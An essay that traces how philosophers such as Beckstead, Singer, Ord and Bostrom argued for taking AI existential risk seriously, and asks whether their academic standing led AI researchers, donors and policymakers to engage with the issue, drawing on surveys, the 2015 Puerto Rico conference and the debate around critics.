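Beckstead's conclusion is broader than Bostrom's, because avoiding catastrophe is only one way to change humanity's path. He also discussed smaller changes that last, such as the adoption of the US Constitution, which different men could easily have written differently and which is now hard to amend. Teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might also have a lasting effect, so a reader could accept all five steps and choose to work on education.

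The thesis contains little about AI specifically, and none of its chapter or section headings mention it. In the introduction, Beckstead lists climate change, bioterrorism, nuclear war and "some scenarios involving dangerous future technologies" as threats to civilisation. He thought reducing existential risk was potentially the most attractive way to shape the future, partly because it works even for people who know very little about the future.

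Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, raised a problem for anyone who focuses on survival. A long future could contain vast misery as well as happiness, so preventing extinction also makes a long miserable future more likely, even if by a smaller amount. Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes might think the chance of a happy future doesn't justify that risk. Beckstead's broader aim partly answers the objection, since a better path includes a happier one, but it doesn't help if people know how to make the future longer but not how to improve it.

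Beckstead was most troubled by an objection about tiny probabilities. He found that the simplest assumptions supporting his thesis also imply what he called "fanaticism", the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. Most people find this view absurd, and it resembles the conclusion that Pascal's mugger relies on.

It is hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong. Suppose someone is certain to receive a prize, and can repeatedly give up 1% of their current chance of winning to make the prize ten times as valuable. Each trade looks sensible, but after 1,000 trades the chance of winning anything is about 1 in 23,000, and after 2,000 it is about 1 in 540 million. Anyone who wants to avoid that outcome has to refuse one of the trades along the way, and explain why a tenfold improvement was not worth a 1% cut at that point.

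Beckstead argued that rejecting fanaticism contradicts other principles that seem very obvious, but that accepting it also seems wrong. He had no solution, and recommended that people keep using their inconsistent principles "tastefully" because nobody knew of a consistent set that did better. Two people with different tastes can't use this advice to settle whether a particular long shot is worth taking.

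He wrote, "I don't have great confidence in my thesis, or claim that others should." He was convinced only that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people gave it too little credence. Even so, it had already led him to consider suffering on factory farms much less important, relative to other problems, than he once had, because he thought that reducing it would do very little to shape the far future.

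### Singer and the value of people who do not exist yet

Peter Singer was by far the best known of these ethicists in 2013, for his arguments about poverty and the treatment of animals. Lewis-Kraus opens his profile with the effect of Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" on MacAskill, who read it at eighteen while at Cambridge.

In August 2013, three months after Beckstead's thesis, Beckstead, Singer and Wage published *Preventing human extinction*, a shorter version of the case for general readers. They began with asteroids. The chance that one large enough to wipe out humanity will hit the Earth this century is about one in a million, and NASA has already tracked most of the large ones nearby. They then listed engineered diseases, nuclear war, extreme climate change and "dangerous future technologies" as other threats, but did not mention AI by name.

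They thought the worst thing about extinction would be the loss of future generations, and illustrated this with the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 70,000 years ago. Many scientists believe that the cold that followed nearly killed off our ancestors. About 3,000 generations and 100 billion people have lived since. If the eruption had killed everyone, they argued, the deaths at the time would have been trivial compared with the loss of all those later lives.

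A critic can reply that people who never exist don't miss anything. Beckstead and colleagues answered with the case of a woman who knows that any child she conceives in the next few months will suffer from several painful diseases and die young. Conceiving the child would be bad for the child, so existence can be bad for someone. If existence could never be good for anyone, having children would always be wrong, because every child runs some risk of a miserable life and nothing could make up for that risk. Most people don't believe that having children is always wrong, so they should accept that existence can also be a benefit.

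The argument works well against anyone who considers only the child's interests. Someone who also counts the parents' happiness could say that this happiness justifies a small risk to the child, and still deny that being born is a benefit. One reader made the simpler point that existing people have everything to lose, while the unborn have nothing to lose.

The article asked for little in practice. Its authors knew of no systematic study of how to reduce the risk of extinction, and thought a reasonable first step was to investigate the question or support people who did. They explicitly left open how high a priority this should be, how much to spend on it, and how it compared with helping the global poor.

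Singer did not become a strong advocate of AI work afterwards. Oxford Political Review's *Is AI safety rather speculative long termism* (2019) quotes him as calling the chances of such disasters "relatively small". He found it hard to choose between reducing a small probability of extinction and having a high probability of helping "concrete people". The article disagreed about AI and claimed "overwhelming evidence" that the risk was no longer small. Its first piece of evidence was Bostrom's survey of AI researchers, which Beckstead and Ord had warned against taking at face value.

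### A chapter for the British government

Beckstead and Ord (2014) gave that warning in *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, the tenth chapter of a report by the British government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport. The Government Office for Science published the report on 19 November 2014 for policymakers, legislators and business people (Oxford Martin School, 2014). The report stated that its views were not government policy.

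Beckstead and Ord first argue in the chapter that people should worry more about technology than about natural disasters. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk of natural extinction were 1 in 500 per century, the chance of surviving that long would be (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, so the risk is probably lower than 1 in 500. Beckstead and Ord did the same calculation for *Homo erectus*, which survived for 18,000 centuries, using a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century. They put the chance of survival below 2% again, but it is about 2.7%. The error does not affect their conclusion.

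The evidence about human technology is less reassuring. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Beckstead and Ord thought it unclear whether humanity could survive hundreds of centuries with nuclear weapons, and expected new technologies to pose equal or greater dangers within decades.

They discussed two of these technologies at length, engineered disease and then AI, which takes up about a third of the chapter. In 2001, Australian researchers accidentally turned mousepox, which doesn't normally kill mice, into a virus that killed 60% of them, including mice immune to the original. By 2003 another team had found a way to raise the death rate to 100%, although it also found treatments.

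They had no similar experiments for AI, so they compared what AI researchers believed. In 2012, Müller and Bostrom had written to the 100 most-cited AI researchers and received 29 replies. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2050 machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The typical answer about the long-term effects on humanity was 60% for a good result, 19% for a roughly neutral one, 13% for a bad one and 8% for an existential catastrophe.

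Beckstead and Ord gave several reasons to treat the figures with caution. AI researchers are experts in building AI, not in forecasting its effects on society, and predictions about AI have a mixed record. The figures express personal confidence rather than measured probabilities, and most of those invited did not answer, perhaps because they found the question silly. But non-response can't fully explain the result. If the 29 who replied gave catastrophe an average probability of 8%, and the other 71 would all have said zero, the average for the whole group would still be about 2.3%.

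They contrasted this survey with a February 2009 meeting that the main American association of AI researchers organised. About 20 leading researchers attended, and one of its three groups considered radical long-term possibilities. That group reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. It recommended telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, but also thought more research on understanding and verifying complex systems would be valuable.

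Beckstead and Ord welcomed the meeting but criticised the organisers for not including anyone who was worried about these outcomes. They also objected that the panel had not explained its scepticism, so other people could not check whether it was justified. Ord's formula requires knowing how likely an argument is to be sound before relying on it, and the panel had offered only its members' judgement.

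They concluded that, because some researchers saw a serious risk from AI and others didn't, it was "impossible to rule out the possibility of a genuine risk". They recommended deeper investigation and asked the government to include long-term risks from AI when it looked for future dangers. They gave no probability. In the introduction, the danger they mentioned from AI was that it might give a single country a decisive strategic advantage, which is a different worry from losing control of a machine.

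The last part of the chapter discusses why governments might neglect such risks even if they believed in them. Everyone benefits when one country reduces the danger, so each country has a reason to leave the work to others. The costs of regulation fall on particular industries, which will notice them, while the benefits are spread thinly and consist mostly of avoided disasters. Many of those benefits go to people who aren't born yet and can't vote. Finally, governments normally learn from their mistakes, which they couldn't do after extinction. These arguments apply to any existential risk, so they don't depend on AI being one.

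### MacAskill's changing emphasis

MacAskill, the movement's other Oxford founder, had made a similar case two months earlier in a September 2014 policy brief, written with Ord, Beckstead, Bostrom and three others (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bostrom and colleagues, 2014). *Unprecedented Technological Risks* uses nuclear weapons as a precedent. The first atomic bomb was a thousand times as destructive as earlier weapons, and hydrogen bombs were a thousand times more powerful again. Only six years passed between Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt and the bombing of Hiroshima. The example supports preparing early for a new technology, but a jointly written brief shows little about how worried MacAskill himself was about AI.

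MacAskill's later work is more definite. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), he and Hilary Greaves credited Beckstead's thesis as a precedent and set out to show that a similar conclusion follows from a much broader set of views. They wrote that strong longtermism, roughly the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter most, was "of the utmost importance". More recently, MacAskill and his colleagues at the research organisation Forethought have worked directly on how to handle the arrival of superintelligence. Their proposals include shaping the character of AI systems and making deals with systems that may not share human goals.

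In 2015, though, many people still thought the movement was mainly about malaria nets and farm animals. The journalist Dylan Matthews was one of them, and he was surprised by what he found at its conference.

### The dispute over Dylan Matthews's article

The Effective Altruism Global conference took place at Google's offices in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. Matthews wrote about it for the news site Vox, and NextBillion published an excerpt as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He later recalled that most of the people he spoke to wanted to talk about AI risk, and that the main panel featured Bostrom, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Nate Soares.

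He left worried that the movement was losing interest in real people. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems* (2015) summarised his suspicion that a movement full of white men from the technology industry was following its own interests. He thought computer scientists had persuaded one another that doing computer science was the best way to save the world.

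Matthews's other main objection was to the arithmetic. When he raised doubts about AI, people at the conference told him that even a minute chance of reducing the risk was better than anything one could do about poverty, because 10⁵² future people might depend on it. He complained that one could use this logic to defend just about anything, in a passage that Ball (2021) reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours*.

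Matthews also doubted that anyone could estimate the probability precisely enough. Suppose a donation has a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of saving 10⁵² lives. It then saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation, far more than any charity for the poor. But if the chance is 10⁻⁶⁶, the expected benefit is 10⁻¹⁴ of a life, which is practically nothing. He asked how anybody could tell which probability was right.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered that they could. In Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), he argued that the second figure was probably wrong. People easily write down numbers like 10⁻⁶⁶, but they rarely have reason to be so confident. Winning a lottery with odds of one in 100 million eight times in a row is a hundred times more likely than an event with that probability. Alexander added that people in the field generally considered arguments from tiny probabilities shaky and did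 not rely on them. Matthews had nevertheless heard one repeatedly at the movement's conference, so he was right to criticise it.

Ryan Carey made the same point at more length in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*. Matthews had said he was unsure whether human-level AI was possible and whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people. Carey replied that being unsure of something is very different from giving it a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, and that Matthews's guesses ought to be closer to 50%. This goes a little too far, since several uncertain things may all have to be true before research on AI safety does any good. If there are five and each has a 50% chance, the combined chance is about 3%. But 3% is still high enough to take the danger seriously without relying on Bostrom's enormous numbers.

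Carey also borrowed a comparison with political campaigns. A volunteer in an American presidential election has perhaps a 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million chance of changing the result, and nobody calls volunteering irrational for that reason. The comparison answers the complaint that one person's contribution is too small to matter. It is less helpful on whether the contribution does good or harm, because a volunteer knows which candidate they are helping, whereas Matthews worried that more AI research might bring the disaster closer. Carey replied that much of the work was outside AI research, including forecasting, strategy and talking to politicians.

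Carey thought critics dismissed people concerned about AI as ignorant if they were not computer scientists and as self-serving if they were. He pointed out that Bostrom had started as a philosopher and Russell had already been an AI professor when he began to worry about the danger.

Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism were more conciliatory. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, to which Beckstead contributed, they wrote that people focused on AI were a minority in the movement, and that many members still considered global poverty the most pressing problem. Some people at the conference had told Matthews that poverty was a "rounding error" compared with AI. The staff rejected this as indefensible, and argued that reducing poverty also has good long-term effects, since healthier people get more education and produce more. They defended work on AI only by saying that the right number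 of people doing it was "quite a bit above zero".

Eleven years later, Matthews changed his mind, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot*, "It is extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong." He had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thought they were much worse at predicting the future than he had believed. Some people he had met at the conference went on to do important work, including Chris Olah, who helped found the AI company Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who shaped the personality of its model Claude.

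Matthews now works for the organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, a funder he had profiled as a journalist, so he is no longer an outside critic. He conceded that he had been wrong to dismiss the idea that AI could become hugely important quickly, but he did not say that he should have adopted any particular estimate of the danger. A commenter on the forum version of *The AI people have been right a lot* made the same distinction, granting that the AI safety community had been right about progress in AI but calling its record on risk a different debate. Multiplying 10⁵² lives by a made-up probability is no more sensible now than it was in 2015.

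### Metzinger and machines that might suffer

All these arguments concern harm that AI might do to people. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who works on consciousness, was one of six authors of a 2015 paper that also considered harm that people might do to machines. Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) published it in German that November for the Effective Altruism Foundation, and an English summary, *Artificial Intelligence: Opportunities and Risks*, followed in December.

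Unlike the earlier texts by Singer and Beckstead, this one is entirely about AI. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's summary, many experts considered it plausible that machines would surpass people in every respect this century. The authors repeated the warning that such machines might not share human goals and could pose an existential risk, and argued that people should take damage on this scale very seriously even if it was unlikely.

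They recommended six measures. Three dealt with nearer-term problems, and included making companies invest more in safety and preparing for mass unemployment, possibly with a basic income. For the long term, they wanted money for safety research and international cooperation modelled on CERN. They opposed banning all risky AI research because they expected the research would then move quickly to countries with lower safety standards.

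Their sixth and most unusual measure was to have ethics commissions, like those that oversee animal experiments, supervise any project that built or tested AI systems that might be able to suffer. They were most concerned about machines modelled on the structure of the human brain. Chalmers had touched on this problem when he wrote that switching off a simulation full of conscious machines would be a form of genocide, but Metzinger and his co-authors proposed regulation to address it.

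The summary is inconsistent about how likely such suffering is. It states in one place only that nobody could exclude the possibility of conscious machines, and in another that certain AI systems were "likely" to have the capacity to suffer. Even the weaker claim justifies some oversight, because programs are easy to copy. If a laboratory runs a million copies of a system that has a 1% chance of being able to suffer, the expected number of sufferers is 10,000.

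The proposal also makes some of the other philosophers' advice harder to follow. Chalmers wanted developers to study early machines in virtual worlds before letting them act in the real one. If those machines can suffer, the tests that protect people may harm the machines, and more thorough tests could do more harm. An ethics commission would have to weigh the protection of people against the harm to machines, and it would first need a way to tell whether a machine was suffering. Committees that oversee animal experiments can look for nerves and behaviour like our own. A machine's behaviour may be a poor guide, since a program that has learned from human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any.

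## Did the philosophers' standing make others willing to engage?

Price hoped that the reputations behind CSER would make AI risk respectable. Testing whether they did means finding out whether some people took up AI risk, or began to speak openly about it, because reputable philosophers had already done so.

The best evidence would be a scientist or donor who said at the time that the philosophers' standing made them willing to engage, especially one who had ignored the same argument from someone without a university post. It would also help if interest rose after the philosophers spoke and before anything else happened that could explain the rise. A reader convinced by Bostrom's book is weaker evidence, because a good argument would be just as good from an unknown author. That reader supports the claim only if they opened the book because of Bostrom's position at Oxford.

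### What Tallinn, Russell and Tegmark said

Tallinn doesn't fit the claim, because he learned about the intelligence explosion from blog posts by Yudkowsky, who had no university position. He recalled checking the Singularity Institute's arguments much as he would check a program for bugs, and they seemed solid to him. He also realised that his software career had given him a kind of brand he could attach to arguments people would otherwise dismiss.

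Tallinn counted Price as a success for this approach, and Price agreed that Tallinn's background had made him listen. This is the best-documented case of reputation making someone willing to engage with AI risk, but it was a programmer's reputation that influenced a philosopher.

Stuart Russell is a more important test because he could reach AI researchers as a colleague. He teaches computer science at Berkeley and co-wrote the field's standard textbook. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said the textbook's first edition, from 1994, had a section called "What if we do succeed?" Bostrom wrote his first paper on superintelligence three years later, so Russell did not get the worry from him.

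GiveWell interviewed Stuart Russell five months before *Superintelligence* came out. In the notes, *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he said the worry had become urgent because progress in many parts of AI had sped up and a company could earn billions from a small improvement to an algorithm. He thought there was less reason to put the subject off than there had been five to ten years earlier. A workshop he ran in the late 1990s, "The Big Picture", had left him thinking that most people in the field had no interest in the long-term effects of major advances.

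Philosophers still had some part in what he did. By the time of the interview he had joined CSER's advisory board, and he used Bostrom's example of a paperclip-making machine to explain why it is hard to give a machine the right goal. He suggested four other people for GiveWell to talk to, and Bostrom was the only philosopher among them.

According to the same notes, the idea of machines harming society had for years belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community, "usually lacking strong technical credentials". This suggests that people judged the idea partly by who held it, which supports part of the claim. It doesn't show that the philosophers' standing helped, because a chair in philosophy doesn't supply the technical credentials that the fringe usually lacked.

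The physicist Max Tegmark, who had worked with Bostrom on the safety of particle colliders, seems to have drawn the same conclusion. He was president of the Future of Life Institute, the American group that CSER had advised. Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Let's Get Prepared!* that the institute was "engaging many of the world's leading AI researchers", along with economists, legal scholars and other experts, but he didn't mention philosophers.

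Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, and had good reason to welcome help from Oxford. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014), he credited the media excitement jointly to Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's new book. But when he turned to whether people should worry, he began with a survey of leading AI scientists.

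### What supporters hoped for

Supporters on internet forums saw at once how Chalmers's paper could help them. One noted that writers on the singularity could now cite a peer-reviewed article by a leading philosopher of mind, though critics would surely bring up his philosophical zombies. Another welcomed the planned symposium because it would let junior academics publish on a subject that interested them but that their colleagues frowned on, and expected the subject to start entering the academic mainstream in 2011.

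A third person predicted that most of the replies to Chalmers would be negative or dismissive. That was wrong, since Chalmers rated 15 of the 25 articles he classified as sympathetic or better. The same commenter had argued that the main problem was getting anyone to take the idea seriously, and the symposium did help with that. It is harder to say whether it freed any junior academics to publish, because nobody seems to have asked them.

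The forum discussion *[LINK] NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* shows a more mixed reaction to Price's 2013 essay. The person who posted the link learned nothing new from the essay but was glad the subject was getting mainstream attention. Another reader called it one of the few mainstream articles to explain how AI could be dangerous without being malicious.

Forum members were much less happy with the comments on the newspaper's own site, which they thought missed the point. One complained that readers there were upvoting the worst ones, and urged others on the forum to add better ones. The forum members were partisan, but if they described the comments accurately, a Cambridge chair was not enough to make a general audience take the argument seriously.

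Some people later entered the field through philosophers, though not necessarily because of the philosophers' standing. Around 2020, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel of the funder Open Philanthropy surveyed people in and around the effective altruism movement about what had influenced them. Several had first encountered the movement in a university class, nearly always in philosophy, and two named Singer's class at Princeton. Others named a popular blog, Wait But Why, whose long post on superintelligence drew on Bostrom and Kurzweil.

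Someone who reads Bostrom's ideas on an informal blog is probably responding more to the ideas than to his job title. Rose and Zabel also chose people they thought had been influenced recently, so their survey can't measure how many others heard the same arguments and dismissed them.

### How people received *Superintelligence*

Bill Gates and Elon Musk both recommended *Superintelligence*. Each was far better known than Bostrom and could bring the book readers no philosopher could have reached. They also attracted opponents. Over the following months, several newspaper columnists tried to refute Gates and Musk, and often got Bostrom's argument wrong.

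Among scientists, Russell became the most useful defender of Bostrom's book. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, attributed the book's impact to its clear account of why superintelligent AI might have terrible consequences and why people should start work well in advance. They didn't give Bostrom's position at Oxford as a reason. If they were right, the book succeeded mostly on its argument, which doesn't support the claim that Bostrom's standing made others willing to engage.

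They also quoted Bostrom's statement that his argument did not require "a big breakthrough in artificial intelligence" to be close. Many critics had attacked him as if it did.

Scott Alexander's blog post *Book Review* (2020), written six years after *Superintelligence*, called Russell's *Human Compatible* "a crystallized proof" that leading scientists now took AI safety seriously enough to write about it at length. Bostrom's book had not given him that proof, because Bostrom was not a top scientist. Alexander had followed the subject since about 2007 and was on Bostrom's side, so his remark suggests he thought Russell's name would do more than Bostrom's to persuade doubters.

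### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

From 2 to 5 January 2015, about 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of AI. According to CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute and CSER organised the private conference and Tallinn paid for it.

Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the eleven members of the conference's scientific committee, none of whom was an academic philosopher. Nine came from AI research or AI companies, including Russell and three founders of DeepMind. The other two were Tegmark and an economist. The organisers kept journalists out and barred participants from repeating what others said without permission, so researchers could discuss odd-sounding dangers without their remarks appearing in the press.

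Bostrom, Price and Ord all attended. Bostrom spoke in the session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", along with Musk, Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman. The other sessions covered jobs, law and ethics, and how people might build human-level AI. AI researchers already considered these other subjects respectable, which probably made it easier for the researchers to come.

The main result was an open letter, which Russell drafted and signed first. It recommended more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and said they "must do what we want them to do". By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed, including all three of CSER's founders, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter, and the total later passed 11,000.

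The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives the open letter's text and lists prominent signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had led the revival of neural networks, are near the top. Price and Bostrom are 44th and 45th, just ahead of Stephen Hawking, and Ord and Vincent Müller are further down. Anyone who signed because of the other names on the list saw many AI researchers before the first philosopher.

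People who signed the letter were asking for very little. It mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction, and Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* noted that the signatories were not calling for a ban on research. Oren Etzioni, who thought Bostrom's concerns far too distant, could sign it without changing his mind. The thousands of signatures therefore show that AI researchers were willing to publicly support safety research, but are much weaker evidence of how many shared Bostrom's fears.

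Conn (2015) wrote in *2015*, a review of the year for the Future of Life Institute, that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the Puerto Rico conference, and that by its end "essentially everyone" there had signed. She was describing her own organisation's success, but the contrast with the sceptical panel of AI researchers in February 2009 is real. Selman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had led that panel, helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference.

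Philosophers were more visible when the audience was politicians and diplomats. In September 2015, Price and Bostrom joined Russell and two other AI researchers at an event in London that many members of parliament attended. In October, Tegmark reported in *AI safety at the United Nations* (2015) that he and Bostrom had been invited to speak there about AI risk. These audiences were willing to hear philosophers, though scientists appeared alongside them on both occasions.

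### What AI researchers already thought

If AI researchers had dismissed the danger until philosophers made it respectable, surveys from before 2014 should show little concern. The philosophers Bostrom and Müller conducted four surveys in 2012 and 2013, including one of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Beckstead and Ord discussed that one in their chapter for the British government.

In their survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) avoided terms such as "singularity", which might have put some people off. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine, then estimated the chance that superintelligence would follow within two years and within thirty years. Finally, they assigned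 probabilities totalling 100% to five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
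| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

The combined figures are misleading because about two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. The two conference groups gave existential catastrophe an average probability of about 22%, while the other two groups gave it about 7%. The best-known researchers' median estimate was a 50% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence, compared with 90% among people from the conferences on artificial general intelligence.

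The low response rate matters because those who didn't reply may have held different views. Among the 100 most-cited researchers, 29 replied, and about 15 of them gave 2050 or an earlier year for a 50% chance. The share of all 100 who would have given such a year could be as low as 15%, if the other 71 would all have given later years, or as high as 86%, if none of them would have. The replies alone can't rule out either extreme, although the missing answers are very unlikely to have been unanimous.

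Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and famous critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he wouldn't think of answering such a biased questionnaire, and that talk of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all work in AI. They then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. The two from the most-cited group expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than their colleagues did. Müller and Bostrom concluded that this gave no support to the worry that sceptics were staying away, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence.

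A survey with a high response rate can still be biased if it goes to an unrepresentative group. The group with the highest rate, 65%, consisted of people already committed to building general AI. A later survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), got only 21%, but its invitation didn't mention the subject, so nobody could decline on the grounds that the subject was silly. The researchers also compared the 406 respondents with 399 people who had not responded and found no sign of a large bias from the characteristics they could measure, though they could not check the non-respondents' opinions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts, with an estimated response rate of 10%, and acknowledged that sceptics may have been less inclined to take part.

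Etzioni disputed Bostrom's use of such surveys in 2016 and ran his own. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. No respondent expected superintelligence within ten years. 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never happen. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

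Dafoe and Russell replied that Etzioni had asked only about dates. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. They added that in Bostrom's survey of the most-cited researchers, more than half of the respondents gave at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. They were right that a distant danger can still be a danger. Bostrom had even written that the experts' median dates were probably too early.

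Some AI researchers were also concerned long before 2008. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

The philosophers did not introduce AI researchers to the danger. Some researchers had believed in it for forty years, and others were willing to estimate its probability when Müller and Bostrom promised them anonymity. Around 2014, more of them began to acknowledge the danger under their own names. This is consistent with the part of the claim that says the philosophers made researchers more willing to speak openly, but something else could have given them the confidence.

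### Other things that changed at the same time

Progress in AI is the most obvious possible reason that others became willing to engage. After 2012, neural networks improved quickly at recognising images and speech, and soon afterwards a DeepMind program learned to play Atari video games using only the screen and the score. "If your newborn baby did that you would think it was possessed," Russell told Quanta Magazine.

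Progress in AI explains the timing of the response better than the philosophers' influence does. Bostrom had published the core of his argument in 2003 and Chalmers had published his in 2010, but neither drew a response close to that of 2015. In the years between, AI improved far more than the arguments did. Russell's own explanation in 2014, before Bostrom's book was published, was that AI was advancing faster and that companies had strong reasons to push it further.

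But faster progress doesn't explain why people worried about this particular danger. Someone impressed by a program that learns video games could have worried about jobs or weapons instead, and many did. Russell said that the community had refined its arguments over several years, and that the most convincing one concerned a machine that is extremely good at pursuing a slightly wrong goal. He illustrated it with Bostrom's paperclip example. Bostrom already had a clear statement of the problem when researchers began to look for one.

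Warnings from Hawking and Musk are another possible explanation, since they reached far more people than any philosopher's. On 1 May 2014, two months before *Superintelligence* appeared, Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published an article warning that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. When CSER publicised the article, it introduced Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as its advisers.

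Hawking's warning was therefore connected to the centre that Price had helped to found. This doesn't show that Price or Bostrom persuaded him, and he wrote the warning with an AI researcher and two other physicists. But it makes little sense to credit Hawking instead of the philosophers, because they were working together.

Money was another incentive to engage. At the end of the Puerto Rico conference, Musk announced a $10 million gift for AI safety research. Nearly 300 groups applied, and in July the Future of Life Institute announced 37 winners, who shared about $7 million, partly from the Open Philanthropy Project. The average grant was around $190,000, enough to interest a university researcher who had never thought about Bostrom. Money can explain the applications fairly well, but not the thousands of signatures, because most signers never applied.

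Musk had read and recommended *Superintelligence*, so Bostrom may deserve some credit for the money too. This is a guess without a statement from Musk about why he gave the money.

The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison between Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They had discussed similar ideas since the 1990s, and Yudkowsky had published many of his by 2008, but only Bostrom had an Oxford professorship and a university press as his publisher. AI researchers responded far more to Bostrom's book. However, the book was also more systematic than a series of blog posts, and it came out when AI was improving quickly. The difference in standing probably mattered, but nobody can say how much of the response it explains.

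### The trouble with philosophers as messengers

In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015), Alexander described how the objections had changed. When he first became interested, people told him to come back when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed it. After Gates, Hawking, Musk, Oxford philosophers and others said they were concerned, critics answered that a few academics and businesspeople might believe such things, but the real experts did not.

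This is some of the best evidence for the claim, because it comes from someone who had been arguing with sceptics throughout and noticed that the old dismissal had stopped working. It also shows that respected outsiders could help only so much. They removed one reason for not listening, but critics immediately found another that only AI researchers could remove.

The new objection was partly fair. A philosopher can show that a powerful machine with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous without knowing how anyone will build it. Dafoe and Russell noted that the mathematician Norbert Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960, when computers were still primitive. But how soon such machines might exist and how to make them safe are questions for people who build them, so Bostrom could explain why safety research was necessary but couldn't do most of it himself. In 2014 Russell thought the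 main obstacle to this research was the lack of a technical framework, and he proposed that about a dozen researchers create one at a retreat of a week or two.

According to GiveWell's notes, AI experts also sometimes took warnings as an attack on their field by people who were afraid of technology. Such warnings are easier to resent when they come from someone in another field. Etzioni's 2016 article quoted an anonymous senior researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni later apologised, and Bostrom accepted the apology.

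Bostrom's wide interests also lost him some goodwill, because they led him to topics that a computer scientist writing about the same danger could have left out. Physics Today reported that the passages in *Superintelligence* on selecting and modifying embryos as a possible route to greater intelligence had raised eyebrows.

Some of the damage came from publicity, and even Russell's strong technical credentials didn't protect him from it. *Physics Today* also retold a story from his book about a meeting where he guessed, strictly off the record, that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* had published his remark with pictures of Terminator robots.

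### Scandals, and new leaders

A field that relies on its advocates' reputations can suffer when those reputations are damaged. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Beckstead ran the FTX Future Fund, which paid for work on AI risk among other things, and MacAskill advised it. Both resigned as the exchange failed. Prosecutors did not accuse either of them of a crime, but both had publicly associated themselves with Bankman-Fried's giving.

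Two months later, Bostrom apologised for his 1996 email to the extropians' mailing list, in which he used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He called the email disgusting and repudiated it.

People who had listened to Bostrom because he was an Oxford professor now had the same kind of reason to stop, though neither episode has any bearing on whether a superintelligent machine would be safe. Critics made use of the episodes, not always carefully. *The Social and Intellectual Context of AI Doomerism* (2023), a blog post by an outsider who disliked the movement, complained that much of the criticism was "hyperbolic, very personal" and mixed unverified claims with public facts.

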